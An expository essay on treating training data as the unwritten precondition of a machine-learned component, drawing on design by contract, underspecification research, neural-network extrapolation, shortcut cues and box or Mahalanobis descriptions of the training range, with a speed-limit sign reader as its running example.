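# Training data as the unwritten input specification of a machine-learned component

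## Written preconditions and what a trained model has in their place

A precondition is a condition on a routine's inputs under which the routine's author promises a correct result. Programmers have written preconditions down since the late 1960s. A machine-learned component, whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, usually has no written precondition. It accepts any input of the right shape, and only its training data indicate where users can rely on it.

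### What a precondition gives the caller

The standard notation comes from *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) by Hoare, who wanted programmers to prove what their programs do by reasoning from the text. He wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if the statement P is true before the program Q starts, the statement R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and it is "true" if the program has no requirements for its inputs. The claim covers only runs that finish. For example, Hoare proves that a small program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction is correct under the precondition "true". The proof holds even though the subtraction never ends when y is 0.

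Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned this idea into a working method called design by contract. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares a call from one routine to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kg, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours, but has no obligation to deliver a parcel that breaks the limits. In software, the caller must satisfy the precondition, and the routine must then produce the result described in the postcondition.

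In an interview with Venners (2003), *Design by Contract*, Meyer illustrates the method with a routine that computes the square root of a number x. The precondition is that x is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result lies within a specified precision of the exact root. The precondition is quick to read, and testing it takes one comparison. Often the caller need not test it at all, because Meyer asks only that the caller guarantee the condition, and some values, such as a sum of squares, are never negative. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, so the caller is at fault if it passes −4 and gets nonsense, while a bad result for x = 9 is a bug in the routine.

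Two of Meyer's other rules are relevant to trained models. Under the No Hidden Clauses rule, a caller who meets every written condition is entitled to the result, and the supplier cannot add conditions afterwards. The second is that a routine with no written precondition has the precondition "true", so its author has promised a correct result for every input that the type allows, such as every real number.

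### A model that reads speed-limit signs

A model that reads speed-limit signs from a car's camera might receive a colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three numbers for each pixel, and return one of eight limits between 20 and 120 km/h. Its input is then an array of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each is a whole number from 0 to 255, the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. Almost all of these arrays would look like television static to a person.

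The input type admits images without a speed limit sign, such as photographs of cats, and the model returns a speed limit for those too. This happens because such a model usually computes one score for each of the eight limits, rescales the scores to add up to 1, and returns the limit with the largest score. It has no ninth score for "no sign here", and nothing in the arithmetic keeps the largest score low when the image contains no sign.

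Under Meyer's rule, the maker of this model has promised a correct reading for all those arrays, though nobody means to promise that. Everyone on the project knows roughly what the conditions of use are (a real sign, from a country that the data cover, close enough to read), but these are not written down anywhere, which makes them hidden clauses. Meyer lets the designer choose whether the caller or the routine handles abnormal inputs, provided that one of them does, but neither the sign reader nor its caller handles them.

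Ideally, the written condition would be "the image shows a speed-limit sign that an attentive driver could read". Meyer discussed a simpler version of this problem in the interview with Venners. The author of a routine that turns a pixel red would like to promise that a person who is not colour-blind will see red, but no formal language can express that, since it refers to something outside the program. Meyer's solution is to promise that the pixel's red, green and blue values fall within a certain range, which a program can check. This is a good substitute for one pixel, but no comparable set of ranges is available for a legible road sign spread over 150,528 numbers.

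Eiffel allows contracts to call functions, so a precondition could also be "the function shows_readable_sign returns true for this image". That function would have to be a trained model, with unwritten conditions of its own. Meyer warns that any function in a contract must be of "unimpeachable quality", which this one would not be. Such a checker may still be worth having if it is wrong less often than the model it guards. But a caller cannot tell from reading the call which images will pass, so it is much less useful as a precondition than "x is at least 0".

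### Training, testing and the assumption underneath

To build the sign reader, engineers collect images and label each one with the correct answer. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called parameters. A training algorithm runs images through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The engineers hold back some of the labelled images from training as a test set and count how many of them the finished model reads correctly.

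In 1969 Hoare complained that a programmer who has tried "a reasonably wide variety of example cases" believes that the program will always work, and he offered proof as the remedy. Testing a model also relies on example cases, but improves on this habit by using statistics to estimate how often the model is right. If a model reads 9,700 of 10,000 test images correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 96.7% to 97.3%. That interval holds for new images only if they come from the same source as the test images, and in the same proportions.

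The training distribution is the probability distribution from which engineers assume the training examples came. Standard practice is to assume that the test images and the images the model will process in use come from it too. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), which uses automated driving as its example, points out that these assumptions are not equally well founded. Engineers usually split one pool of data into training and test parts, so those two match more or less by construction. But they either do not know whether the pool matches what the model will encounter on the road or silently assume that it does.

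Tools can help with the easy part, which is checking data that already exists. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (2026), for instance, proposes contracts for calls to machine-learning libraries, including one kind that tests whether training and test data have similar enough distributions. That test needs both datasets to be available when it runs, so it can't check future inputs, such as the images a car will photograph next winter.

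Suppose the sign reader's training images came from cars that drove in Germany, in daylight or at dusk, between April and September. The support of the training distribution is the smallest closed set of inputs with total probability 1. (A closed set includes its own boundary. Without this requirement, a smallest set might not exist.) If the cars could never have encountered snow, pictures of signs half buried in it are outside the support. Of all the concepts here, the support looks most like a precondition, because an input is either in it or not. But developers have only a sample from the distribution, so they can't look up its support.

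An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution, regardless of how it looks. The cat is out-of-distribution, and so is a July photograph from Austria that anyone would take for a German one.

If the manufacturer starts selling the car in Norway, snowy signs become common, but the correct answer for each image stays the same. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs the model receives without a change in the right answers. In Britain, a 50 in much the same red ring means miles per hour, so a model that reports kilometres per hour needs a different answer to the same picture. Kuwajima and colleagues treat covariate shift, distributional shift and concept drift as names for one phenomenon, the growing gap between test data and operating data. It seems better to keep the two cases apart, since more pictures can fix the Norwegian problem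 but only new labels can fix the British one.

A user mostly cares about the competence region, the set of inputs on which the model's error is acceptably low, whether or not they resemble the training data. This region can extend beyond the support, since the model may also read Austrian signs well. It can also exclude inputs inside the support, such as images where low sun on a September evening washes out the digits.

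A distribution also differs from a precondition in that a model's average accuracy over the distribution may not hold for a narrower range of inputs. In Hoare's logic, a program that is correct under some precondition is also correct under any stricter one, so a square-root routine that works for all x of at least 0 also works for x between 5 and 10. Suppose, however, that 9,000 of 10,000 test images show daylight and the model reads 99% of them correctly, while the other 1,000 show dusk and it reads 79% of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but a haulage firm whose lorries run only at dusk gets 79%, even though all its images lie within the distribution's support.

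### Three statements of the idea

In 2019 three groups of engineers argued, in different words, that data occupy the place where a specification ought to be.

Under DO-178C, a key safety document for aircraft software, developers break high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, into low-level requirements precise enough for a programmer to turn into code. A trained model has no such low-level requirements. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) propose treating the training data as an abstract form of low-level requirement, because the data, together with the learning algorithm and the model's structure, determine what the software does. They translate the DO-178C checks on low-level requirements into nine things to establish about training data. For instance, the data should relate to the intent of the high-level requirements, be free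 of bias, and cover faults as well as normal operation.

Banks and Ashmore's example is an invented neural network that decides whether a drone has landed on an unprepared strip. If engineers could record landings only in some weather conditions, the operator may have to keep the drone to those conditions until more data arrive. That restriction is a precondition inferred from a gap in the data. The example also shows how data can fail as a requirement. A very smooth landing in the wet can produce almost the same sensor readings as flight but be labelled "landing", so the training data contradict themselves. Fixing this may require an extra sensor. Banks and Ashmore think the nine areas are necessary but do not claim they are sufficient. They present the list in a short position paper and did not try it on a real system.

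Kuwajima and colleagues instead propose that the test data should serve as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Engineers would first describe the environment in which the model will work, then specify a matching distribution of test data, and only then assemble training data that make the model perform well on it. In their sample specification, fine days make up 40% of the test data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. Each condition also has its own targets. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of each on a rainy night. Separate targets address the haulage firm's problem, at least for the conditions listed in the specification.

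They say that current practice leaves preconditions implicit in the training data, where nobody describes them. To assess the consequences, they compared 366 quantities used in SQuaRE, an international family of software quality standards, with four weaknesses of learned models. By their own judgement, only 20 of the 1,464 combinations cause problems. But the affected quantities include the number of functions tested in different operating environments and the number of distinct contexts of use that the product must serve, which are the quantities one would consult to learn where a product works.

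Something like this proposal has since come into use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes how developers who build on large language models increasingly encode requirements directly as reference datasets, scoring rules and thresholds, and run these throughout the system's life.

The third group, Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019), focus on the missing specification. In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, they observe that learning from examples is attractive precisely for concepts that are hard to define, such as "pedestrian", and that the lack of a specification makes it hard to assess safety. They propose extracting a generally accepted benchmark for the concept and using it to find gaps in both the dataset and the model.

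A later paper from the same group illustrates two of the problems they had in mind. In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) note that WordNet, a lexical database of English, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Earlier researchers had found that a commonly used pedestrian dataset lacked them too. The group searched Google's collection of digitised books for words that occur near "pedestrian" and narrowed 1,329 terms to 135, including "wheelchair". They turned such terms into simple statements (a pedestrian may have a wheelchair) and added images where a dataset lacked the variant. They report that this targeted addition satisfied accuracy requirements better than brute-force machine learning did. This is one concept in one field, but it suggests that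 a partial specification from outside the data can be worth the effort.

The three disagree partly over which data count. If the training data are the requirements, they should match conditions on the road, but on Kuwajima's view they need not. An engineer who finds the sign reader weak on snow can add snowy images until they make up a third of the training set, and the test data will still describe the road. Kuwajima's account seems better for a caller, because test data record the conditions under which somebody checked the component. In practice this advantage mostly disappears, since the test set usually comes from the same pool as the training set.

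Rahimi's group raises a more awkward problem with treating the data as the specification. A dataset without wheelchair users would define a pedestrian as somebody who is not in a wheelchair, and a detector that missed wheelchair users would be correct. Nobody accepts this, so there has to be some standard outside the data. The other two groups each have one, since Banks and Ashmore require training data to relate to the high-level requirements, and Kuwajima and colleagues want test data to reflect the operating environment. "The data are the specification" is best read as a description of where the information is at present. That information is incomplete, because models that agree on every training image can differ on others.

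Little of this has been settled since. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) still caution in their survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) call specifying training data an open challenge and remark that assumptions about the context of use are often hidden in the choice of a dataset.

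Their own case, a Siemens device that detects cooling faults in electric motors, starts with a readable precondition, an indoor environment, and derives the data requirements from there, which is the reverse of the sign reader. Engineers and researchers drew a cause-and-effect diagram and used it to work out what the data must contain. For example, it must include cooling faults at different surrounding temperatures, because a sudden change in room temperature can heat the motor's surface without any fault. This order is preferable, but most people who pick up a trained model have only what the data produced and no condition to start from.

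*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for documents that record the assumptions under which a learned component should operate, and that change with the model and its training data. Such a document is a stated envelope, a written description of the inputs for which somebody claims a certain performance, with the evidence for the claim. It is not a formal guarantee, and the paper says the same of its own specifications.

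It is unclear whether anyone can write a good precondition for the sign reader. Kuwajima and colleagues thought that preconditions become difficult to define when inputs have many dimensions, and suggested that examples should cover whatever the written part leaves uncertain. They did not show how difficult, or whether some kinds of description work better than others. This leaves open whether the range that training data imply can be described at all for inputs made of 150,528 numbers and, if it can, what the description would have to contain before a caller could use it as callers use "x is at least 0".

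## How training data fix a model's behaviour, and where they leave it open

Training measures the sign reader's errors only on the images the engineers collected. The finished model still returns an answer for every other image, because it computes all its answers from the same parameters. Those other answers depend partly on the data and partly on three choices: the architecture (the form of the formula), the initialisation (the parameters' starting values, usually random), and the optimiser (the rule that turns measured errors into adjustments to the parameters).

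### Two networks that agree on every example

Most image models are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple units. In a common type, each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Two very small ReLU networks are enough to show what data leave open:

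f1(x) = x

f2(x) = x + max(0, x − 1)

Suppose that every training input lies between 0 and 1 and that the right answer is always x. The ReLU networks f1(x) = x and f2(x) = x + max(0, x − 1) both have zero error, because the extra term in f2 is 0 at every example. (ReLU units can produce x itself as max(0, x) − max(0, −x).) At x = 3, however, f1 gives 3 and f2 gives 5. More examples between 0 and 1 would not distinguish them, however many there were. The network x + c·max(0, x − 1) also fits the data perfectly for any number c, and the right choice of c gives any answer at x = 3.

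Whether training produces f1 or f2 depends on the architecture, the initial parameter values and whether weight decay is used. Take a model of the form a·x + c·max(0, x − 1), where a and c are the parameters. The standard optimiser, gradient descent, changes each parameter according to how much a small change in it would alter the error. The training inputs are all 1 or less, where changing c has no effect on the output, so c keeps its initial value. If c starts at 0, the result is f1, and if it starts at 1, the result is f2. Many engineers add weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards 0 at each step, and then the result is close to f1 from either start. An architecture without the max term could only give f1.

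However, f1 is not necessarily correct. If x is a parcel's weight in kilograms and a courier charges double for each kilogram above the first, f2 is correct, but an engineer with data only on light parcels cannot tell.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, even when the data and the architecture stay the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave this condition its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

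D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic as an example. The standard SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and it has two parameters: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and a disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 1.5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, and two forecasts that fitted the data equally well had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

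Epidemiologists close this gap with knowledge from outside the case counts, such as how long patients stay infectious and how often people meet. In *Loop Polarity Analysis to Avoid Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Martin and Kinney (2023) tried something similar by giving a neural network information about whether each feedback loop in a simulated epidemic was speeding up or slowing down. They reported better accuracy on epidemics whose parameters came from very different distributions than those used in training.

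To see whether large networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial parameters and the other random choices. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a bigger model whose training begins on a far larger image collection. They tested all the models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on versions that software had severely altered, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

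| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 ResNet runs have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varies more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Ordinary test scores did not help in choosing between the runs, since every 95% confidence interval for the correlation between these scores and accuracy on an altered set included zero. Still, the seed matters less than the pixelation itself, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points on average, while the runs differ from each other by only a few points. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed is a conservative test of how much models with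 equal scores can differ, because it produces only some of those models.

They found the same pattern in a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage performed similarly on images from the four cameras in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a fifth camera that was not. Two of the versions predicted probabilities that matched the true rates of disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras, but not on the fifth. The fifth camera supplied only 287 images, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be due to chance in a test that allowed for the small number (p = 0.007).

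D'Amour and colleagues call a test score a contract about average performance on the training distribution. All 50 ResNet runs meet it, but it does not cover performance on pixelated images.

More recent work mostly confirms that the problem persists. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a preliminary simulation study in medical imaging, adds a term for the variation between seeds, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a stricter property, whether it can be proved that no change to an image below a set size alters the model's answer. The number of images for which this can be proved varies widely between seeds. For models that read handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, but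 for models that detect frost on Mars the correlation was as low as 31%. An engineer who trains many copies and keeps the best one may therefore be choosing a copy that scored well by chance.

### What networks do far from the data

Even where the training data leave a model's behaviour open, training leads to some continuations much more often than others, and researchers have found several regular patterns.

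Outside the range of their training data, ReLU networks tend to continue in straight lines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, on various curves and measured their outputs beyond the data. Along any line from the origin, the outputs fitted a straight line with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit) almost as soon as the data ended. The researchers also proved that this happens for two-layer networks in an idealised setting, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps, where the slope of the line depends on the training data and the direction. So a network that has learned x² between −1 and 1, and leaves that range with a slope of about 2, will give about 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9.

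A classifier whose scores grow in straight lines can become more confident as inputs get further from the training data. It turns scores into confidences by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose there are two classes whose scores, far from the data in some direction, grow as 0.3α and 0.2α, where α is the distance. The confidence in the leading class is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.1α)), which is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Radial basis function networks avoid this because their scores fade with distance from the training examples. Far away, their confidences become equal, which would be 12.5%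 each for eight speed limits.

Hein and colleagues also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a trained network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three others. The proof does not apply to real images, because a pixel can't be brighter than its maximum. Even after they cut the enlarged noise back to the valid range, though, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

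In apparent contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards one constant answer. This was usually close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 30% of the sign reader's training images showed a limit of 50, its confidence in 50 would drift towards 30% on strange images. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, three ways of measuring error, and two families of architecture. The researchers measured how strange the new data were by training a small model to tell them from the training data and recording how well it did.

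In their explanation, the weights in each layer amplify patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, until the result consists mainly of the constants that each layer adds. In the networks they examined, those constants together came close to the best constant answer.

A model that reverts to the best constant choice on unfamiliar inputs can be useful. Kang and colleagues trained models to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With eight equally common classes, a blind guess earns 1/8 − 4 × 7/8 = −3.375 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain, and a model that reverts to it will abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

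These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups studied different departures from the training data. Hein's proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, while most of Kang's inputs are rotated, blurred, noisy or drawn in another style. Hein's measurements on ordinary images fit both accounts. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. Confidence fell, as Kang describes, but stayed far above the 10% that ten equally common classes would give. Kang and colleagues report exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the model, and they do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

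Adding a single layer normalisation can change how a network behaves far from its training data. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a layer so that they have the same average and spread for every input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, for infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks without it, some training set makes the output grow without limit. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the output, averaged over initialisations, stays below a fixed bound for every input, however distant. The bound depends on the training data and may be loose. Ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units behaved the same way on three simple curves.

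Bounded outputs can still be wrong. One of the three curves was a straight line, which the network without normalisation correctly continued, while the normalised networks levelled off. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that some normalised networks with the lowest possible training error still give arbitrarily large outputs. Only the initialisation and the course of training keep the optimiser away from those parameter settings, so the guarantee depends on them as well as on a good fit to the data. As in the toy example, where c could take any value, minimising the training error does not by itself determine the network's behaviour.

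In *SSA* (2025), transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, learned to infer a straight-line function from a few example points supplied with each question. They did well when the test functions came from the same distribution as the training functions, but their error rose sharply as the test functions became more varied, at every model size tried. A target as simple as a straight line is therefore not always enough to make a network generalise correctly beyond its training data.

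### Accidental cues

The failures so far involve inputs that differ visibly from the training data. A model can also give a wrong answer, or a right answer for the wrong reason, to an input that looks entirely typical, because the data specify accidental cues, called shortcuts, along with the intended ones.

D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier work on a skin cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink and cancer appeared together in the training images. In use, the network would see lesions before any doctor had marked them. Collecting more images from the same clinics would not have helped, because ink would have predicted cancer in those images too, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse on the test set.

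In other cases the intended cue and the accidental one work equally well on the data. Suppose that nearly all the signs showing 120 in the sign reader's training images stand beside motorways. A network can get them right by reading the digits or by recognising the road, and its test score is the same either way. The two methods give different answers at motorway roadworks, where the sign shows 80. Motorways and signs showing 80 are both common in the data, but they don't appear together. Xu and colleagues make the same point with camels that appear only in deserts. They proved that their idealised networks learn a linear rule everywhere if the training data extend in every direction, and a missing combination breaks that condition.

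The random seed can decide which cue a network uses. Using different random seeds, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each copy in 20 separate runs. One of the tasks was working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the 100 models' accuracy on it ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But in a test of gender associations with occupations, the correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The test sentences contained enough information to show whom the pronoun referred to without any such association.

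Shortcuts matter for any attempt to use the training data as a precondition. The photograph of the roadworks resembles the training images in every respect that anyone would think to list, so it would pass a check based only on resemblance to the data.

### When the data settle the answer

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a simple setting, when examples determine the right answer for every input. The inputs form an infinite list, such as the whole numbers; each is labelled yes or no; and the true rule is one of a known set of candidates. Examples come from a training distribution, and an evaluation distribution, which may be different, determines how much each error counts.

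Suppose the set of candidates is finite and the training distribution has full support, so every possible input has a probability above zero. Then a learning method exists that, with enough examples, brings the error as low as desired under any evaluation distribution fixed beforehand, whichever candidate is true. This is because any two different candidates disagree on at least one input, and that input will eventually appear in the training data. A finite set has only finitely many pairs, so one sample size is enough, with high probability, to expose a disagreement between every two different candidates.

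Without full support, learning can fail even if the training distribution covers infinitely many inputs. Suppose the candidate rules include "yes for every number" and "yes for even numbers only", and that only even numbers appear in training. Every example has the label yes under both rules, so the learner gets no information about 7, however many examples it sees. Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible with any set of three or more candidates. With three rules and only two labels, at least two rules must agree on any given input, so some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training distribution covers only those inputs, the examples never distinguish the two rules, and any learner will have an error above some fixed level at least half the time for one of the candidates.

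For the sign reader, the assumption of a finite set of functions is easy to accept, because a network with a fixed architecture and 32-bit parameters can compute only finitely many functions. It is harder to accept that one of these functions reads every sign correctly. The training data also cannot have full support, because cars that drove only between April and September give snow-covered signs a probability of zero. Even full support ensures little at realistic sample sizes. If one image in a million shows a particular condition, a set of 100,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The theorem also concerns the best possible learning method, and gradient descent may not be that method.

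Full support is sufficient but not necessary, because a narrow range of examples can determine the rule everywhere if the candidates are restricted enough. Yang and colleagues cite a result about finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time and have a limited number of internal states. If such a machine has at most q states, its answers on all strings of up to 2q − 2 characters fix its answers on strings of every length. For 10 states, that means strings of up to 18 characters. Without a restriction like this, there is no such guarantee, and Yang and colleagues give the example of models that fit five-digit addition perfectly but fail on six digits. They also prove that for any set of more than two candidates and any number of training inputs, some selection of inputs leaves the true rule undecided.

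### The training range and the competence region

Models often succeed outside their training data, which is a fair objection to treating those data as a limit on use. BiT was right on about 72% of photographs with severe changes in brightness, and on about half of those in ObjectNet. Restricting a model to inputs like its training examples would mean giving up a great deal of useful performance.

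Models sometimes extrapolate successfully because their architecture already contains part of the solution. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why graph neural networks, which process networks of points and connections, can find shortest paths on graphs larger than any they trained on. The shortest distance to a point is the minimum, over its neighbours, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the last connection. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the trained part has to learn only the addition, which is linear, so continuing in a straight line beyond the training data gives the correct result. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports a case where the built-in knowledge is a symmetry. Over five training seeds, a network designed to respect rotation controlled a block-pushing task about as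 well at orientations absent from training as at familiar ones, while an ordinary network's error grew by 9.6 degrees on average (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 13.1). Five seeds are few, but the gap is large compared with the variation between them.

In cases like these, someone built a known fact about the problem into the network. The BiT results, by contrast, are measurements. Nobody can point to a fact that guarantees 72% on brighter images, and the results hold for the kinds of change that somebody tested.

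The competence region also doesn't cover the whole training range. The inked lesions and the motorway roadworks are examples of one reason, and another is that some groups make up only a small part of the data. When D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a skin-condition classifier, accuracy on one of the darker skin types, about a fifth of the test images, varied between versions more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03, a result they call exploratory). Patients with that skin type were in the training data, but the model's accuracy for them still depended partly on the random seed.

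The training range is a property of the data, so every model trained on those data shares it, whereas the competence region is a property of one trained model. If the manufacturer retrains the sign reader on the same images with a new seed, the old tests on snowy signs no longer show how well the new model reads them. The training range is easy to state for the toy networks, where it is the interval from 0 to 1. For images of 150,528 numbers, stating it requires choosing a shape first, such as the convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents that contains every example.

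## Describing the range by shape: boxes, hulls and manifolds

A geometric description treats each training example as a point, with one coordinate for every number in the input, and draws a shape around the points. The sign reader's photographs become points in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and a new input meets the precondition if it lies inside the shape. Simple shapes are easy to write down, but they include inputs that look nothing like the data. Shapes that follow the data more closely take more memory to store and more computation to check, and in many dimensions they exclude almost every new input, including those the model handles well.

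### Boxes

The simplest shape is a box. For each feature (a number in the input), the engineer records the lowest and highest values in the training data. With d features, this takes 2d numbers, and checking a new input takes at most 2d comparisons. A caller can read each bound as easily as "x is at least 0".

Boxes work well as preconditions when there are few features and each has a clear meaning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a benchmark built around a neural network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network has five inputs, such as the distance, angle and speed of an approaching aircraft relative to the one being advised. It returns one of five pieces of advice: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

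The engineers who designed the software wrote nine conditions for the network to meet. One is that it must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. The benchmark expresses this as an interval for each of the five inputs and a condition on the output. Verification software then looks for an input inside the box formed by the intervals that breaks the output condition, or proves that none exists. This is very close to Hoare's scheme, but the intervals came from people who knew about aircraft, not from training data.

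When the box comes from data, a typical new input may fall outside it by chance. Suppose there are N training examples, and a new input comes from the same distribution. Take one feature with continuous values, so that no two are equal. Each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the lowest, so the new one is the lowest with probability 1/(N + 1), and the highest with the same probability. It therefore lies within the training range with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). If the d features are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the new input lies inside the box with probability

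((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d

Suppose a box spans the smallest to the largest training value of each feature, and the features are independent. With 1,000 training examples, the chance that a new input from the same distribution falls inside the box is 99.8% for one feature, 82% for 100 features and 13.5% for 1,000 features. This chance is approximately e^(−2d/N) for d features and N examples, so the number of examples needed to keep it constant grows in proportion to the number of features. With 150,528 features, the box needs about 2.9 million examples to accept 90% of typical inputs.

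For real images, the box fails in the opposite way. Their pixels are not independent, because neighbouring pixels have similar values, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Once the collection contains, for every pixel and colour, one image with the value 0 and another with the value 255, the box includes every possible array, including television static.

Even a box of sensible size accepts any combination of values, as long as each value is within its own range. Suppose the sign reader's data record the hour and brightness of each image, and include June images taken at noon and at dusk, around ten in the evening. The box then accepts an image taken at ten in the evening that is as bright as one taken at noon.

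### Familiar values in new combinations

In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such combinations matter. They studied world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after a given action, so that planning software can choose a robot's moves. In one simulated task, the training data show an expert pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. The researchers tested the models on new tasks in the same simulator, such as moving around the block without touching it, or placing it over the target to form a plus sign.

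They wanted every value in the new tasks to be familiar, so they compared each factor (the block's position, for example, or the movement command) with the training data in three ways:

- The range test is the box, and it requires at least 99% of the new values to lie between the training minimum and maximum.
- The Mahalanobis test measures how far a value x lies from the training average μ, in units that reflect how the data spread: (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where Σ is the table of variances and correlations. For a single number this is the squared distance in standard deviations. At least 95% of the new values must be no farther out than the nearest 99% of the training values.
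- A density estimate checks that the new values do not fall where training values are rare.

With two correlated numbers, the Mahalanobis test's boundary is a tilted ellipse instead of a rectangle, so the test could reject the bright image at ten in the evening. But Nam and colleagues deliberately tested one factor at a time, each with at most four numbers. Every factor in all eight new tasks passed, although combinations of factors were often rare or absent in training.

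Some of the networks received the true positions and angles instead of images, so misread images could not explain their errors. On new tasks that involved contact with an object, their prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as on the original task. The largest multiples partly reflect how small the original errors were, but planning software that used these networks also performed much worse. It succeeded in 71% to 74% of attempts to insert a peg into a slot, but only 17% to 25% of attempts to pull one out. On tasks without contact, it did as well as on the original tasks or better.

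The training data explain part of this. An expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a network can predict the next position accurately while ignoring the action it receives. When Nam and colleagues replaced the expert's actions with others, predictions changed less where the expert's behaviour had been most uniform. This is a shortcut like the surgical ink, but testing each factor separately could never have exposed it.

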